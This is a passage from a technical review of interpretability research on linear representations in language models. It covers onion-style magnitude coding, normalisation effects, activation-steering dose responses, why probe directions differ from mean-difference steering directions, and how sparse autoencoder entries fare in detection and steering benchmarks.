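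The same direction can be described as coding both presence and value. If it stores latitude, a threshold at 45 degrees detects whether a place is north of the 45th parallel. Both descriptions are accurate, so the experiments that removed directions are better evidence of which variable the network uses than the probe is.

### When magnitude stores position

Distance along a value-coding direction measures something about the concept itself, but *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports networks in which it measures something else. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a single state vector after each one. Csordás and colleagues trained one type, the gated recurrent unit, to read a random sequence and then repeat it. While repeating a sequence, the network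 received each symbol it produced as its next input. The training set had a million sequences, each with one to nine symbols chosen from 30, and the networks' states had 48 to 1,024 numbers.

They first expected the network to store the symbol at each position in its own linear subspace, with the first symbol along one set of directions and the second along another. To test this, they searched for the best division into subspaces, copied the contents of some subspaces from one sequence's state into another's, and checked whether the network produced the corresponding mixture. This worked for large networks but not for small ones. Using a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols worked for medium-sized networks too, but not for the smallest.

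A third idea came from the gates, which control how much of each input enters the state. In a network with 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together, so later symbols entered at smaller and smaller scales. Csordás and colleagues therefore learned one vector for each symbol and a set of scales for each position. To replace A with B in the third position, they subtracted A's vector from B's, multiplied the result by the scales for that position, and added it to the state. The middle columns of the table show how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence.

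| State size | Sequences repeated correctly | Edit: subspace per place | Edit: subspace per pair | Edit: scale per place | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

They call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. A toy model they built shows the mechanism. It multiplies the first symbol's vector by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on, and adds the results. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), then

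A followed by B gives (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.4),

B followed by A gives (0, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.4, 1).

To repeat the first sequence, the model outputs the symbol with the largest entry, which is A. It then subtracts A's vector, which leaves (0, 0.4), so B's entry is now the largest. The scale must shrink by more than half at each step so that the remaining symbols can't add up to more than the current one. With a factor of 0.4, they add up to less than 0.67 times the current one.

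A lies along the same direction in both states, at 1 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The network will output A in both cases, and only the timing differs. The 0.4 means that A comes second, whereas under the scaling condition it would mean that A is weaker. A followed by A gives (1.4, 0), where the larger value means that A is in both places, not that there is more of A's quality.

A linear classifier can't detect whether the second symbol is A. For sequences of three symbols, each A or B, the reading along A's direction is the sum of the scales of the places that contain A. The possible readings are 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4 and 1.56. The second symbol is A only when the reading is 0.4, 0.56, 1.4 or 1.56. The readings 1 and 1.16 fall between these, so no single threshold can separate the two cases. The reading along B's direction doesn't help, because it is always 1.56 minus the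 reading along A's.

Linear probes recovered only 1% of sequences from the two smallest sizes of trained network. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time recovered 92% and 97%.

Small networks can store sequences linearly, and 64 numbers leave enough room for 30 symbols in nine places. Csordás and colleagues showed this by training networks that didn't receive their own output while repeating. At size 64 these networks still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences. The onion appeared only when the network could feed each symbol back in and remove it.

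The evidence for an onion in the small networks is that the scale edits worked and the linear methods failed. The scale edits alone would not be enough, since they also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each place.

"A in second place" has its own vector, 0.4 times A's, and the state is an ordinary sum of such vectors, so the addition condition still holds. Under some looser definitions that count length as part of a direction, each of these features also has its own direction. But the vectors for A in different places are identical once scaled to unit length, so the direction identifies the symbol and not its place.

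Lee and colleagues list the onion among the counterexamples to the strong form, but it gives little evidence of how often large models use magnitude this way. An onion suits a task that needs items in order, but a model can't read a later item, such as the fifth, directly from it. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but they didn't test any.

### What normalisation leaves

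In a typical transformer, a normalisation step rescales the whole residual stream vector before each layer uses it. The step divides the vector by a measure of its size, in some versions after subtracting the average entry, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If we ignore the weights and divide by length, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every feature at once therefore doesn't change the layer's normalised input.

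Scaling a vector to length 1 preserves only the relative sizes of its components. Suppose "in French" and "favourable" lie along separate axes. A text with a French value of 2 and a favourable value of 0 has the vector (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0). If the favourable value is also 2, the vector is (2, 2), which becomes (0.71, 0.71). The scaled French value has fallen from 1 to 0.71, although the original value is still 2. Raising the original French value to 4, 8 and 16 brings the scaled value to 0.89, 0.97 and 0.99. Each doubling adds less than the one before, and the scaled value never exceeds 1.

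An onion representation could still work after normalisation because it depends on relative sizes. If the network removes A from (1, 0.4), leaving (0, 0.4), normalisation would enlarge the remainder to (0, 1). Csordás and colleagues' peeling probe normalises its input in a similar way.

The total length also affects how far a layer's update turns the vector. The layer takes a rescaled copy as input but adds its update to the original. If the original is twice as long, the same update turns it only about half as far.

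In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether the total length of an activation vector carries information about concepts. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Probes on vectors rescaled to length 1 did nearly as well as probes on the original vectors, while probes given only the length were close to chance. For these concepts, the information lies in where the activation vector points. Where it points could still reflect how warm a review is, since a warmer review can have a larger share of its vector along the sentiment direction.

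### Does behaviour follow the dose?

Even if doubling a feature's vector doubles the feature's intensity, normalisation suggests that doubling the steering strength will less than double its effect. Researchers have measured how the effect changes with steering strength, but they often summarise it with a single number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) fits a straight line to the model's average preference for the intended answer at several steering strengths and uses the slope to measure steerability.

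A slope summarises the response to steering well only if that response is roughly a straight line. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted dose-response curves and rejected the assumption of a straight line. The slope depends on which doses the researcher tries, and it shrinks when behaviour reaches a ceiling. The paper instead compares curves by how far one is shifted from another along the dose axis, which can be measured even when the curves' heights are hard to compare.

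Very strong steering can weaken the intended effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then faded. The coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that the effect of increasing steering strength depends on the trait. Autonomy and deference increased with strength until the model's behaviour suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate strengths made performance worse, and higher ones led to a different stable behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it. Probe accuracy didn't predict whether steering worked. Steering failed for risk calibration (probe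 R² = 0.795) but worked for deference (probe R² = 0.737).

Average curves also hide differences between examples. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, steering moved about a third of examples the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. Most of these tests used a single steering strength, so they show whether the response had the right sign but not how it grew with strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that one fixed vector is often too simple to match how a model represents a behaviour.

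Part of the irregularity arises because the same coefficient can turn a short activation vector much further than a long one. Suppose the steering direction is (1, 0) and we add 5 times that vector. An activation of (0, 5) becomes (5, 5), which is 45 degrees from the steering direction. An activation of (0, 20) becomes (5, 20), which is still 76 degrees away.

Scaling the steering coefficient to the length of the activations doesn't necessarily make steering strengths comparable. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used this scaling in a two-billion-parameter model, where the typical activation length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same coefficient therefore added a vector 2.5 times as long at layer 24, and the paper attributes a collapse in coherence there to the longer vector.

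Aparin and Gaintseva turned each activation vector until the cosine of its angle with the steering direction reached a chosen value, then varied its length separately. At a cosine of 0.7, making the vector 20% longer than the original lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the intended concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. In these tests, the angle largely determined how much of the concept appeared, and the length affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

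They suggest that a longer vector leaves more capacity for other information. But at a fixed angle, the steered concept makes up the same proportion of the vector at every length, and normalisation removes the difference in length before the next layer processes it. The benefit must therefore come later, when the layers add their updates to vectors of different lengths.

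## Why is the best direction for detecting a concept not the best one for changing it?

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice called "probe-then-steer", in which researchers fit a linear probe for a concept, scale its weights to length 1, and add a multiple of that vector to the model's activations. But the vector that detects a concept best usually differs from the one that changes it best, even in an idealised network that follows the 2022 formula exactly. This is surprising if a concept is a direction, because the same vector should presumably be best for both.

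### Reading a feature and writing it

In the earlier example with W₁ = (1, 0) for "in French" and W₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for "favourable", a text with values 2 and 1 had the activation vector (2.6, 0.8), and interference made W₁ read its French value as 2.6. The vector (1, −0.75) gives the right answer:

1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.

It does so for every text, because its dot product with W₁ is 1 and its dot product with W₂ is 0. The equivalent vector for "favourable" is (0, 1.25), whose dot product with W₂ is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

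Suppose we want to make the text more French by one unit. Adding W₁ gives (3.6, 0.8), and the two exact readers return 3 for French and 1 for favourable, as intended. Adding (1, −0.75) instead gives (3.6, 0.05), for which they return 3.56 and 0.06. This makes the text more French than we wanted and removes nearly all its praise.

W₁ is a writing vector, which the network adds to the activations when the feature is present. The vector (1, −0.75) is a reading vector, which recovers the feature's value and therefore has to cancel every other feature that overlaps with it. They point the same way only if W₁ is orthogonal to all the other writing vectors. (The causal inner product of Park and colleagues corrects for a mismatch of this kind at the final layer.)

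In superposition no vector can cancel every other feature, so the best reading vector depends on which of them vary most in the data. Suppose the favourable value varies across texts with variance s², and random noise of variance 1 affects every axis. The best linear reader of French then points along

W₁ − 0.6k W₂, where k = s²/(1 + s²).

If every text is equally favourable, k is 0 and the best reader is W₁. If s² is 1, it points along (1, −0.29), and as s² grows it approaches (1, −0.75). A probe for French trained on weather reports could therefore point in a different direction from one trained on film reviews, even though the network writes the feature along W₁ in both kinds of text.

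### Filters and patterns

A *filter*, such as a linear probe, is the vector that best predicts the concept from the activations. A *pattern*, such as the mean difference, describes how the activations change when the concept changes. Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction in 2014 for recordings of brain activity, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks.

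Δμ is the difference between the class means, and Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix of how much the activations of texts in the same class vary along each axis and how each pair of axes varies together. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the linear score that best separates them uses the weights Σ⁻¹Δμ, known as Fisher's discriminant.

Suppose Δμ = (1, 1) and the two axes are uncorrelated within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry of Δμ by the variance on that axis, so the probe's weights are (0.25, 4). The class means differ equally on both axes, but the second axis gets 16 times the weight because its variance is 16 times smaller. The angle between the probe and the mean difference is 41 degrees, a cosine of 0.75.

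When we score texts with the mean difference, the class averages are 1 + 1 = 2 apart. With the probe, they are 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 apart. The standard deviation within each class is √4.25, or about 2.06, for both scores, so the probe separates the classes about twice as well. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The AUROC is about 0.93 for the probe and 0.75 for the mean difference, compared with 0.5 for chance.

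Multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern. Here, multiplying (0.25, 4) by the variances gives (1, 1), and in general Σ(Σ⁻¹Δμ) = Δμ. The covariance of all the texts together also works, and computing it requires no labels. It equals Σ plus π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of texts with the concept, and the added term turns any vector into a multiple of Δμ. With equal classes, that term contributes 0.25 × 4.25 × (1, 1), so the result is about 2.06 × (1, 1), which has the same direction. The product measures how strongly each axis varies with the probe's score, while the weights are only used to compute that score.

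A probe can even give a large weight to an axis that contains no information about the concept. Suppose Δμ = (1, 0), both variances are 1, and the noise on the two axes has a correlation of 0.8. The best probe points along (1, −0.8). It subtracts the second axis to remove shared noise from the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88. But steering with these weights would make a large change to the second axis, which is unrelated to the concept.

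In the first example, suppose the average hostile review is at (0, 0) and the average favourable one is at (1, 1). The probe scores them 0 and 4.25. The shortest push that raises the hostile review's score to 4.25 follows the probe's weights and ends at about (0.07, 1.06). This barely changes the review's position along the first axis, so a later layer that relies on that axis would still respond as if the review were hostile. Adding the mean difference instead moves the review to (1, 1), the average position of favourable reviews.

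Fel and colleagues point out that the distinction also matters for erasure. If a researcher projects the probe's direction out of these activations, the class averages still differ by 0.94 along the remaining direction, and a new probe gets an AUROC of 0.63. Projecting out the mean difference instead makes the averages equal, so a linear probe can no longer detect the concept.

### Testing the directions in between

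The argument so far assumes two bell-shaped classes and a single concept. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether it holds in language models. They compared a whole family of directions running from the probe to the mean difference:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1.

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to the variance on every axis. The larger λ is, the less the real differences in variance matter and the closer w comes to the direction of the mean difference. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, setting λ to their average, 2.125, gives a direction 24 degrees from the mean difference, and ten times that λ gives one about 5 degrees away. Sadeghi and Becker, who call the average variance τ, needed a positive λ in any case because they had fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated covariance had no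 inverse.

The experiments used three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3, at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the probe scored true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The experiments measured steering by how much it raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe scored 1,000 held-out Yelp reviews. The steering prompt was the beginning of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the experiments measured how far steering shifted the odds from eight negative words to eight positive ones.

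A direction might appear to steer well only because it disrupts the model more. They therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, defined as the average change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 Wikipedia sentences.

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The directions that steered best were much closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The table gives the ranges of λ, in multiples of τ, whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The last two columns show how strongly the direction at λ = τ steers, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

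| Concept and model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ, main test | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

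For truthfulness, the best probe was a weak steering direction, and no direction in the family clearly beat the mean difference. In the main test for sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction partway between them had an effect 27% to 56% larger.

Much of that difference came from using different texts for probing and steering. The sentiment probe used the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted the directions on the steering prompts, the advantage of the intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The probe direction also became a much weaker steering vector. The one figure above 100% occurred because the matched truthfulness prompts omitted an instruction to answer carefully, which cut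 the effect of Gemma's mean difference to a third. Even there, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were.

That ordering is the robust result. They repeated the main test at ten depths for both concepts and all three models, and the ordering held in 59 of the 60 combinations. In the exception, an early layer of LLaMA, the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. When they rotated the activations towards a direction instead of adding a vector, the ordering also held in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare.

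A simple approximation, that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along the mean difference, reproduces much of the pattern. A direction's relative effect is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how many times as hard one can push along it for the same side effect. The directions at the probe end had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the approximation predicts 38% of the mean difference's effect in LLaMA and 33% in Qwen, but the measured values were 21% and 25%. At 10τ, the prediction was within a percentage point of the measured value in both models.

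Gemma's mean difference contains a large component that neither detects nor steers the concept. As a probe, the mean difference was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but it still changed the model's behaviour. Poor detection therefore doesn't show that a direction is useless for steering.

The probe direction sometimes steers a model nearly as well as the mean difference does. Sadeghi and Becker asked LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma trivia questions and used both methods to find a direction for having no correct answer to give. Steering with either direction made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The mean difference raised this rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points respectively, and the probe direction by 32, 28 and 18.

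### Carrying directions between models

Yao and colleagues noted that a change of coordinates affects probes and steering vectors differently, so researchers also have to convert them differently when moving them from one model to another. If model B's activations were the same as model A's but twice as large, researchers would have to double the steering vectors and halve the probe weights.

Real models differ in more complicated ways, so Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on neutral text. They sent steering vectors forward through the map from A to B. For probes they used the map from B to A, transposed. (This amounts to translating B's activations back into A's space and applying A's probe there.)

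Each rule worked poorly for the other kind of direction. Probes carried into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors lost most or all of their accuracy above chance. Gemma's mean difference, carried into the other models by the rule for probes, had almost no steering effect or a slightly reversed one. When carried by the rule for steering vectors, it had 62% to 81% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference.

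With the correct rules, probes kept 81% to 91% of the receiving probe's AUROC above chance, while mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases. That could mean that directions for detecting a concept are more alike across models than directions for changing it, but the comparison is rough. An AUROC near its maximum barely falls even when a probe gets noticeably worse. When Sadeghi and Becker instead measured the gap between the classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65% to 79%, which was more than mean differences kept in 9 of the 12 cases. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. The maps also fitted the concept texts poorly, so they may account for some of the loss in steering.

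### Values and shortcuts

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme result in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They studied four values that matter in questions about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to the future. For each value, they trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and computed a mean difference, which they call a contrast direction. The cosines between the two directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.09. Three of the four were below 0.031, and 95% of random pairs of directions in that space have a cosine smaller than that in absolute value.

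Pan and colleagues conclude that detection and control occupy different subspaces, but their two methods also used different labels. For example, the probe had to detect whether a question involved social justice. The contrast direction was the model's activations when asked to answer as someone who cares about social justice, minus its activations under a neutral prompt. A question can involve social justice without the model arguing for it, so the low cosines may partly reflect two different concepts.

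Low cosines can also occur for a single concept. If the difference between the class means is Δμ = (10, 1) and the within-class variances are 100 and 0.1, the ideal probe points along (0.1, 10), and its cosine with Δμ is only 0.11. In theory the cosine can be arbitrarily close to zero, but it is always positive.

Pan and colleagues' own steering results contradict their claim that the probe directions are "causally inert". They had judges compare steered and unsteered answers from a smaller Llama model, then calculated how often the intended value gained emphasis minus how often other values did. The difference was 5.8 percentage points for the probe directions and 5.9 for the contrast directions.

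The contrast directions did much better, reaching 14.0 points, after a correction that made the push for one value orthogonal to the contrast directions of the others. For most pairs of values, the contrast directions had cosines between 0.5 and 0.9, apparently because every persona made the model more opinionated. Applied to W₁ and W₂ from the French example, the correction would replace (1, 0) with (1, −0.75), the reading vector. The advice to steer with writing vectors may not apply here, because it assumes that each writing vector contains only its own feature. If every mean difference also includes opinionatedness, removing the shared part can make the steering more specific.

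Fel and colleagues compared filters and patterns as ways to stop an image classifier from using a shortcut. They assembled 2,066 training pictures in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a model could learn to classify the background and ignore the bird. During training, they penalised the classifier for responding to changes along a background direction. They measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified worst.

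With the mean difference as the background direction, worst-group accuracy was above 94%. With Fisher's discriminant, it was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. The earlier example suggests why. If the background shifts the activations by (1, 1) and the penalty applies only to the probe's direction, (0.25, 4), a classifier with weights (1, −0.06) incurs almost no penalty, but its output still changes by 0.94 when the background changes.

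Fel and colleagues also tried a family of directions chosen for both how well they predict the concept and how much the activations vary along them, with increasing weight on the variation. Accuracy levelled off around the mean difference, and one direction slightly beyond it improved the nonlinear classifier by about 1.5 points. Accuracy then fell as the direction turned towards the axis of greatest variation, which had little to do with the background. This experiment changed how a vision model trained rather than steering a finished one, but it supports the same conclusion, that the best detector can miss much of what a network responds to.

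### Correlates, echoes and noise

Wattenberg and Viégas call this mismatch a predict/control discrepancy. They mention a simpler explanation for it, which is that probes pick up accidental correlations. For example, if favourable reviews contain more exclamation marks, adding a sentiment probe's direction to the model's activations may change the punctuation more than the opinion.

This alone doesn't explain why the mean difference steers better, since the mean difference also contains the exclamation marks. But filtering makes the problem worse for the probe. Suppose that in the example with Δμ = (1, 1), the first axis stores the opinion and the second stores the exclamation marks, which vary less within each class. The mean difference weights both axes equally, while the probe gives the exclamation marks 16 times as much weight as the opinion. A dataset with equal numbers of exclamation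 marks in both classes would remove this problem, but the probe would still differ from the mean difference wherever the noise on different axes is correlated.

Wattenberg and Viégas propose another source of discrepancy, which they present as speculative. A transformer's attention layers copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. If a layer applies a matrix A to what it copies, the new vector for token i is

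tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁,

where tᵢ is the token's own vector and tᵢ₋₁ belongs to the token before it. Their example is toxicity. If v is the direction for a toxic word, the next token's vector will contain Av, which means that the *previous* word was toxic. They call v and Av echo vectors because they represent the same concept in different places. If A is a random rotation in a space with many dimensions, v and Av will be nearly orthogonal, and a sparse autoencoder could list them as two separate features.

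The best probe then depends on which tokens researchers train it on. A probe trained on many tokens might learn v + Av. One trained only on the last token, often a harmless word or a full stop, might learn Av alone. But the toxicity of the next word could depend more on v than on Av, so the best steering vector would be some other mixture of the two. Researchers would have to find that mixture by intervening, because it depends on how later layers use each copy, which they couldn't learn from any dataset or covariance matrix.

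Sadeghi and Becker found that detection depended somewhat on token position. When they took a direction fitted at the last token, applied it to every token and kept the highest score, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of model and concept. Echo vectors would produce such a drop, but so would any other difference between last tokens and earlier ones. A mismatch of positions can't fully explain the gap between probing and steering, because the gap remained for sentiment when the probe read the token where steering began.

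Some of the discrepancy may be estimation error. The mean difference requires only two averages, whereas a probe also has to estimate how thousands of axes vary together, often from a few thousand examples. Gao and colleagues tested stability by refitting each direction 20 times, discarding a fifth of the examples each time, and comparing the results. The mean difference was more stable across layers than their tuned probe, which was more stable than a probe with a fixed setting. The tuned probe classified better than the mean difference, by about 4 percentage points at the best layer. Tuning a probe for accuracy and stability makes it a better detector, but neither criterion measures whether the direction changes what the model does.

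### Which vector is the feature's direction?

The 2022 formula describes how a network builds an activation vector, so under that formula a feature's direction is the writing vector Wᵢ. A probe's weights are not that direction, because they also depend on what else varies in the dataset. In a sparse autoencoder, the decoder direction is the closer counterpart to Wᵢ, and the encoder direction resembles a filter.

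The mean difference is the obvious estimate of Wᵢ, but it often seems to contain much besides Wᵢ. Pan and colleagues' contrast directions contained opinionatedness, and Gemma's mean differences had near-chance AUROCs. In Gemma, directions that gave less weight to the noisiest axes detected the concept far more accurately than the mean difference and steered at least as well. They may have been closer to Wᵢ.

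The best direction for changing a feature might instead be the vector that the network uses to read it. If a later neuron has weights r, adding a vector u changes its input by r·u, so a u of fixed length has the most effect when it points along r. Later layers have to read the feature despite interference, just as a researcher's probe does, so training might give them weights similar to the probe's. Steering along the probe's direction would then work best.

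Sadeghi and Becker's measurements are evidence against that expectation, at least for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen. Pushing along the probe direction caused fewer side effects than a push of the same length along the mean difference, but it changed the answers less, even when they pushed harder to compensate. The layers that produce the answer seem to be more sensitive to the mean difference than to the best detector. It is an open question why these layers would detect the concept less accurately than a linear probe can. One possibility is that they detect it through many neurons, each with its own weights, in which case no single vector describes how the network detects the concept.

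The choice of vector affects any test of whether a model uses a concept. In LLaMA, steering along the probe direction produced about a fifth of the effect of steering along the mean difference. A researcher who tried only the probe direction could have concluded that the model detects truthfulness but hardly uses it.

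## Why does a learned dictionary give yet another direction, and is there one correct set?

Unlike a probe or a mean difference, a sparse autoencoder uses no labels. It fits its whole dictionary at once, by minimising

squared reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty.

In some versions the penalty is the sum of the entries' activations, and in others it is the number of active entries. A larger penalty weight λ gives sparser but less accurate reconstructions. Other versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of entries active for each input. The objective has no term for sentiment, truthfulness or any other concept, so an entry corresponds to a concept only if that helps reconstruct activation vectors from a few entries.

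### Mixed entries and scattered concepts

Suppose a network represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so a blue square is at (1, 1). If the dictionary has one entry for blue and one for square, rebuilding the blue square takes two active entries with a total activation of 2. A single entry with decoder direction (0.71, 0.71) can rebuild it with an activation of 1.41. The single entry has the lower penalty whether the penalty is based on the number of active entries or their total activation, so training favours it if blue squares are common and the dictionary has room. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) extend the example to three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but a dictionary with nine entries, one per combination, needs only one active at a time.

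A concept can also be scattered over several entries, and the mean difference then matches none of their decoder directions. If we write each activation vector as its reconstruction plus an error, and subtract the average over hostile reviews from the average over favourable ones, the constant vector cancels, which leaves

Δμ = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + the difference in average error.

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of entry i, and gᵢ is how much more active that entry is, on average, for favourable reviews than for hostile ones. Suppose an entry for praise has direction (1, 0) and is more active by 1, and an entry for exclamation marks has direction (0, 1) and is more active by 0.5. The mean difference is then (1, 0.5), which is 27 degrees from the praise entry's direction.

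Probes and encoder directions both act as filters, but a probe predicts a label that a person chose, while an encoder direction predicts how much of one dictionary entry to use in the reconstruction, given the other entries that could supply part of it. An entry's encoder and decoder directions can also differ from each other. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that the cosines between them form two distinct groups, and it discards entries with a cosine of 0.1 or less as collapsed or inconsistent.

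### Detecting and steering with dictionary entries

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these directions on 500 concepts taken from automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope entries. For each concept they fitted probes and mean differences to 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The test texts included misleading cases, such as a related word used in another sense. From the autoencoder entry whose description supplied the concept, they used the encoder direction to detect the concept and the decoder direction to steer. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

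The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Dictionary entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary entry chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The two bottom rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing the entry that best separated the labelled texts raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries contained good detectors, but choosing by description often picked other entries. The test is also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914.

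Choosing a better detector slightly reduced the steering score. The probe detected the concept as well as the mean difference did but steered much worse. The vector trained for both detection and steering did well at each, so one direction can serve both purposes. None of these methods steered as well as asking the model to include the concept, which scored 0.894.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoder's poor results to the descriptions, which tend to name single tokens and miss broader concepts. A description of what activates an entry can also fail to predict how the entry affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two separately with an input score and an output score. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens that the decoder direction would promote most if it fed directly into the model's output. The input score is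 the share of the entry's most activating tokens that appear in the list. For the output score, they amplify the entry while the model reads "In my experience," and measure how probable and how highly ranked the list's best token becomes.

One entry at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82, for forms of the word "primary", and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school", as if the previous word were "primary". An entry at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, for forms of the word "hair". Amplifying it moderately produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few entries scored high on both. Input scores were highest in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third. Both were low in between.

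Arad and colleagues then reran the steering test on the nine-billion-parameter model, keeping only entries with an output score of at least 0.1. LoRA, in the table, is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary entries, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
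| Dictionary entries, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Scores with selection are about three times the original ones, but at layer 31 most of the increase came from rerunning the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the change on rerunning. The averages with selection also leave out concepts whose entries failed the threshold, while the other methods' averages cover all 500.

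Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) instead replaced the entries' automatic descriptions with Stack Exchange tags. They kept the 50 best matches on each forum, leaving out rare tags and entries with very low output scores. They chose each entry's steering strength using 15 instructions at a time, compared with five in the original benchmark. On several forums, the entries then steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, and therefore better than the mean difference, but not as well as prompting. In one example, when they amplified an entry for alcohol and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and advised drinking responsibly.

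Some of the improvement probably came from simpler concepts, since prompting also did better with the new labels. But the entries scored nearly as high as prompting when only the rating for containing the concept was counted. Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference, so good labels were enough to find many entries that steer. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of autoencoders, they could not steer the model well.

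All three studies of Gemma used dictionaries from the same public collection. The autoencoders' scores rose mainly because researchers changed which entries they tested, how they labeled those entries and how they ran the test. A low score can therefore result from a wrong label even when the dictionary contains a suitable direction.

### The same data with a different seed

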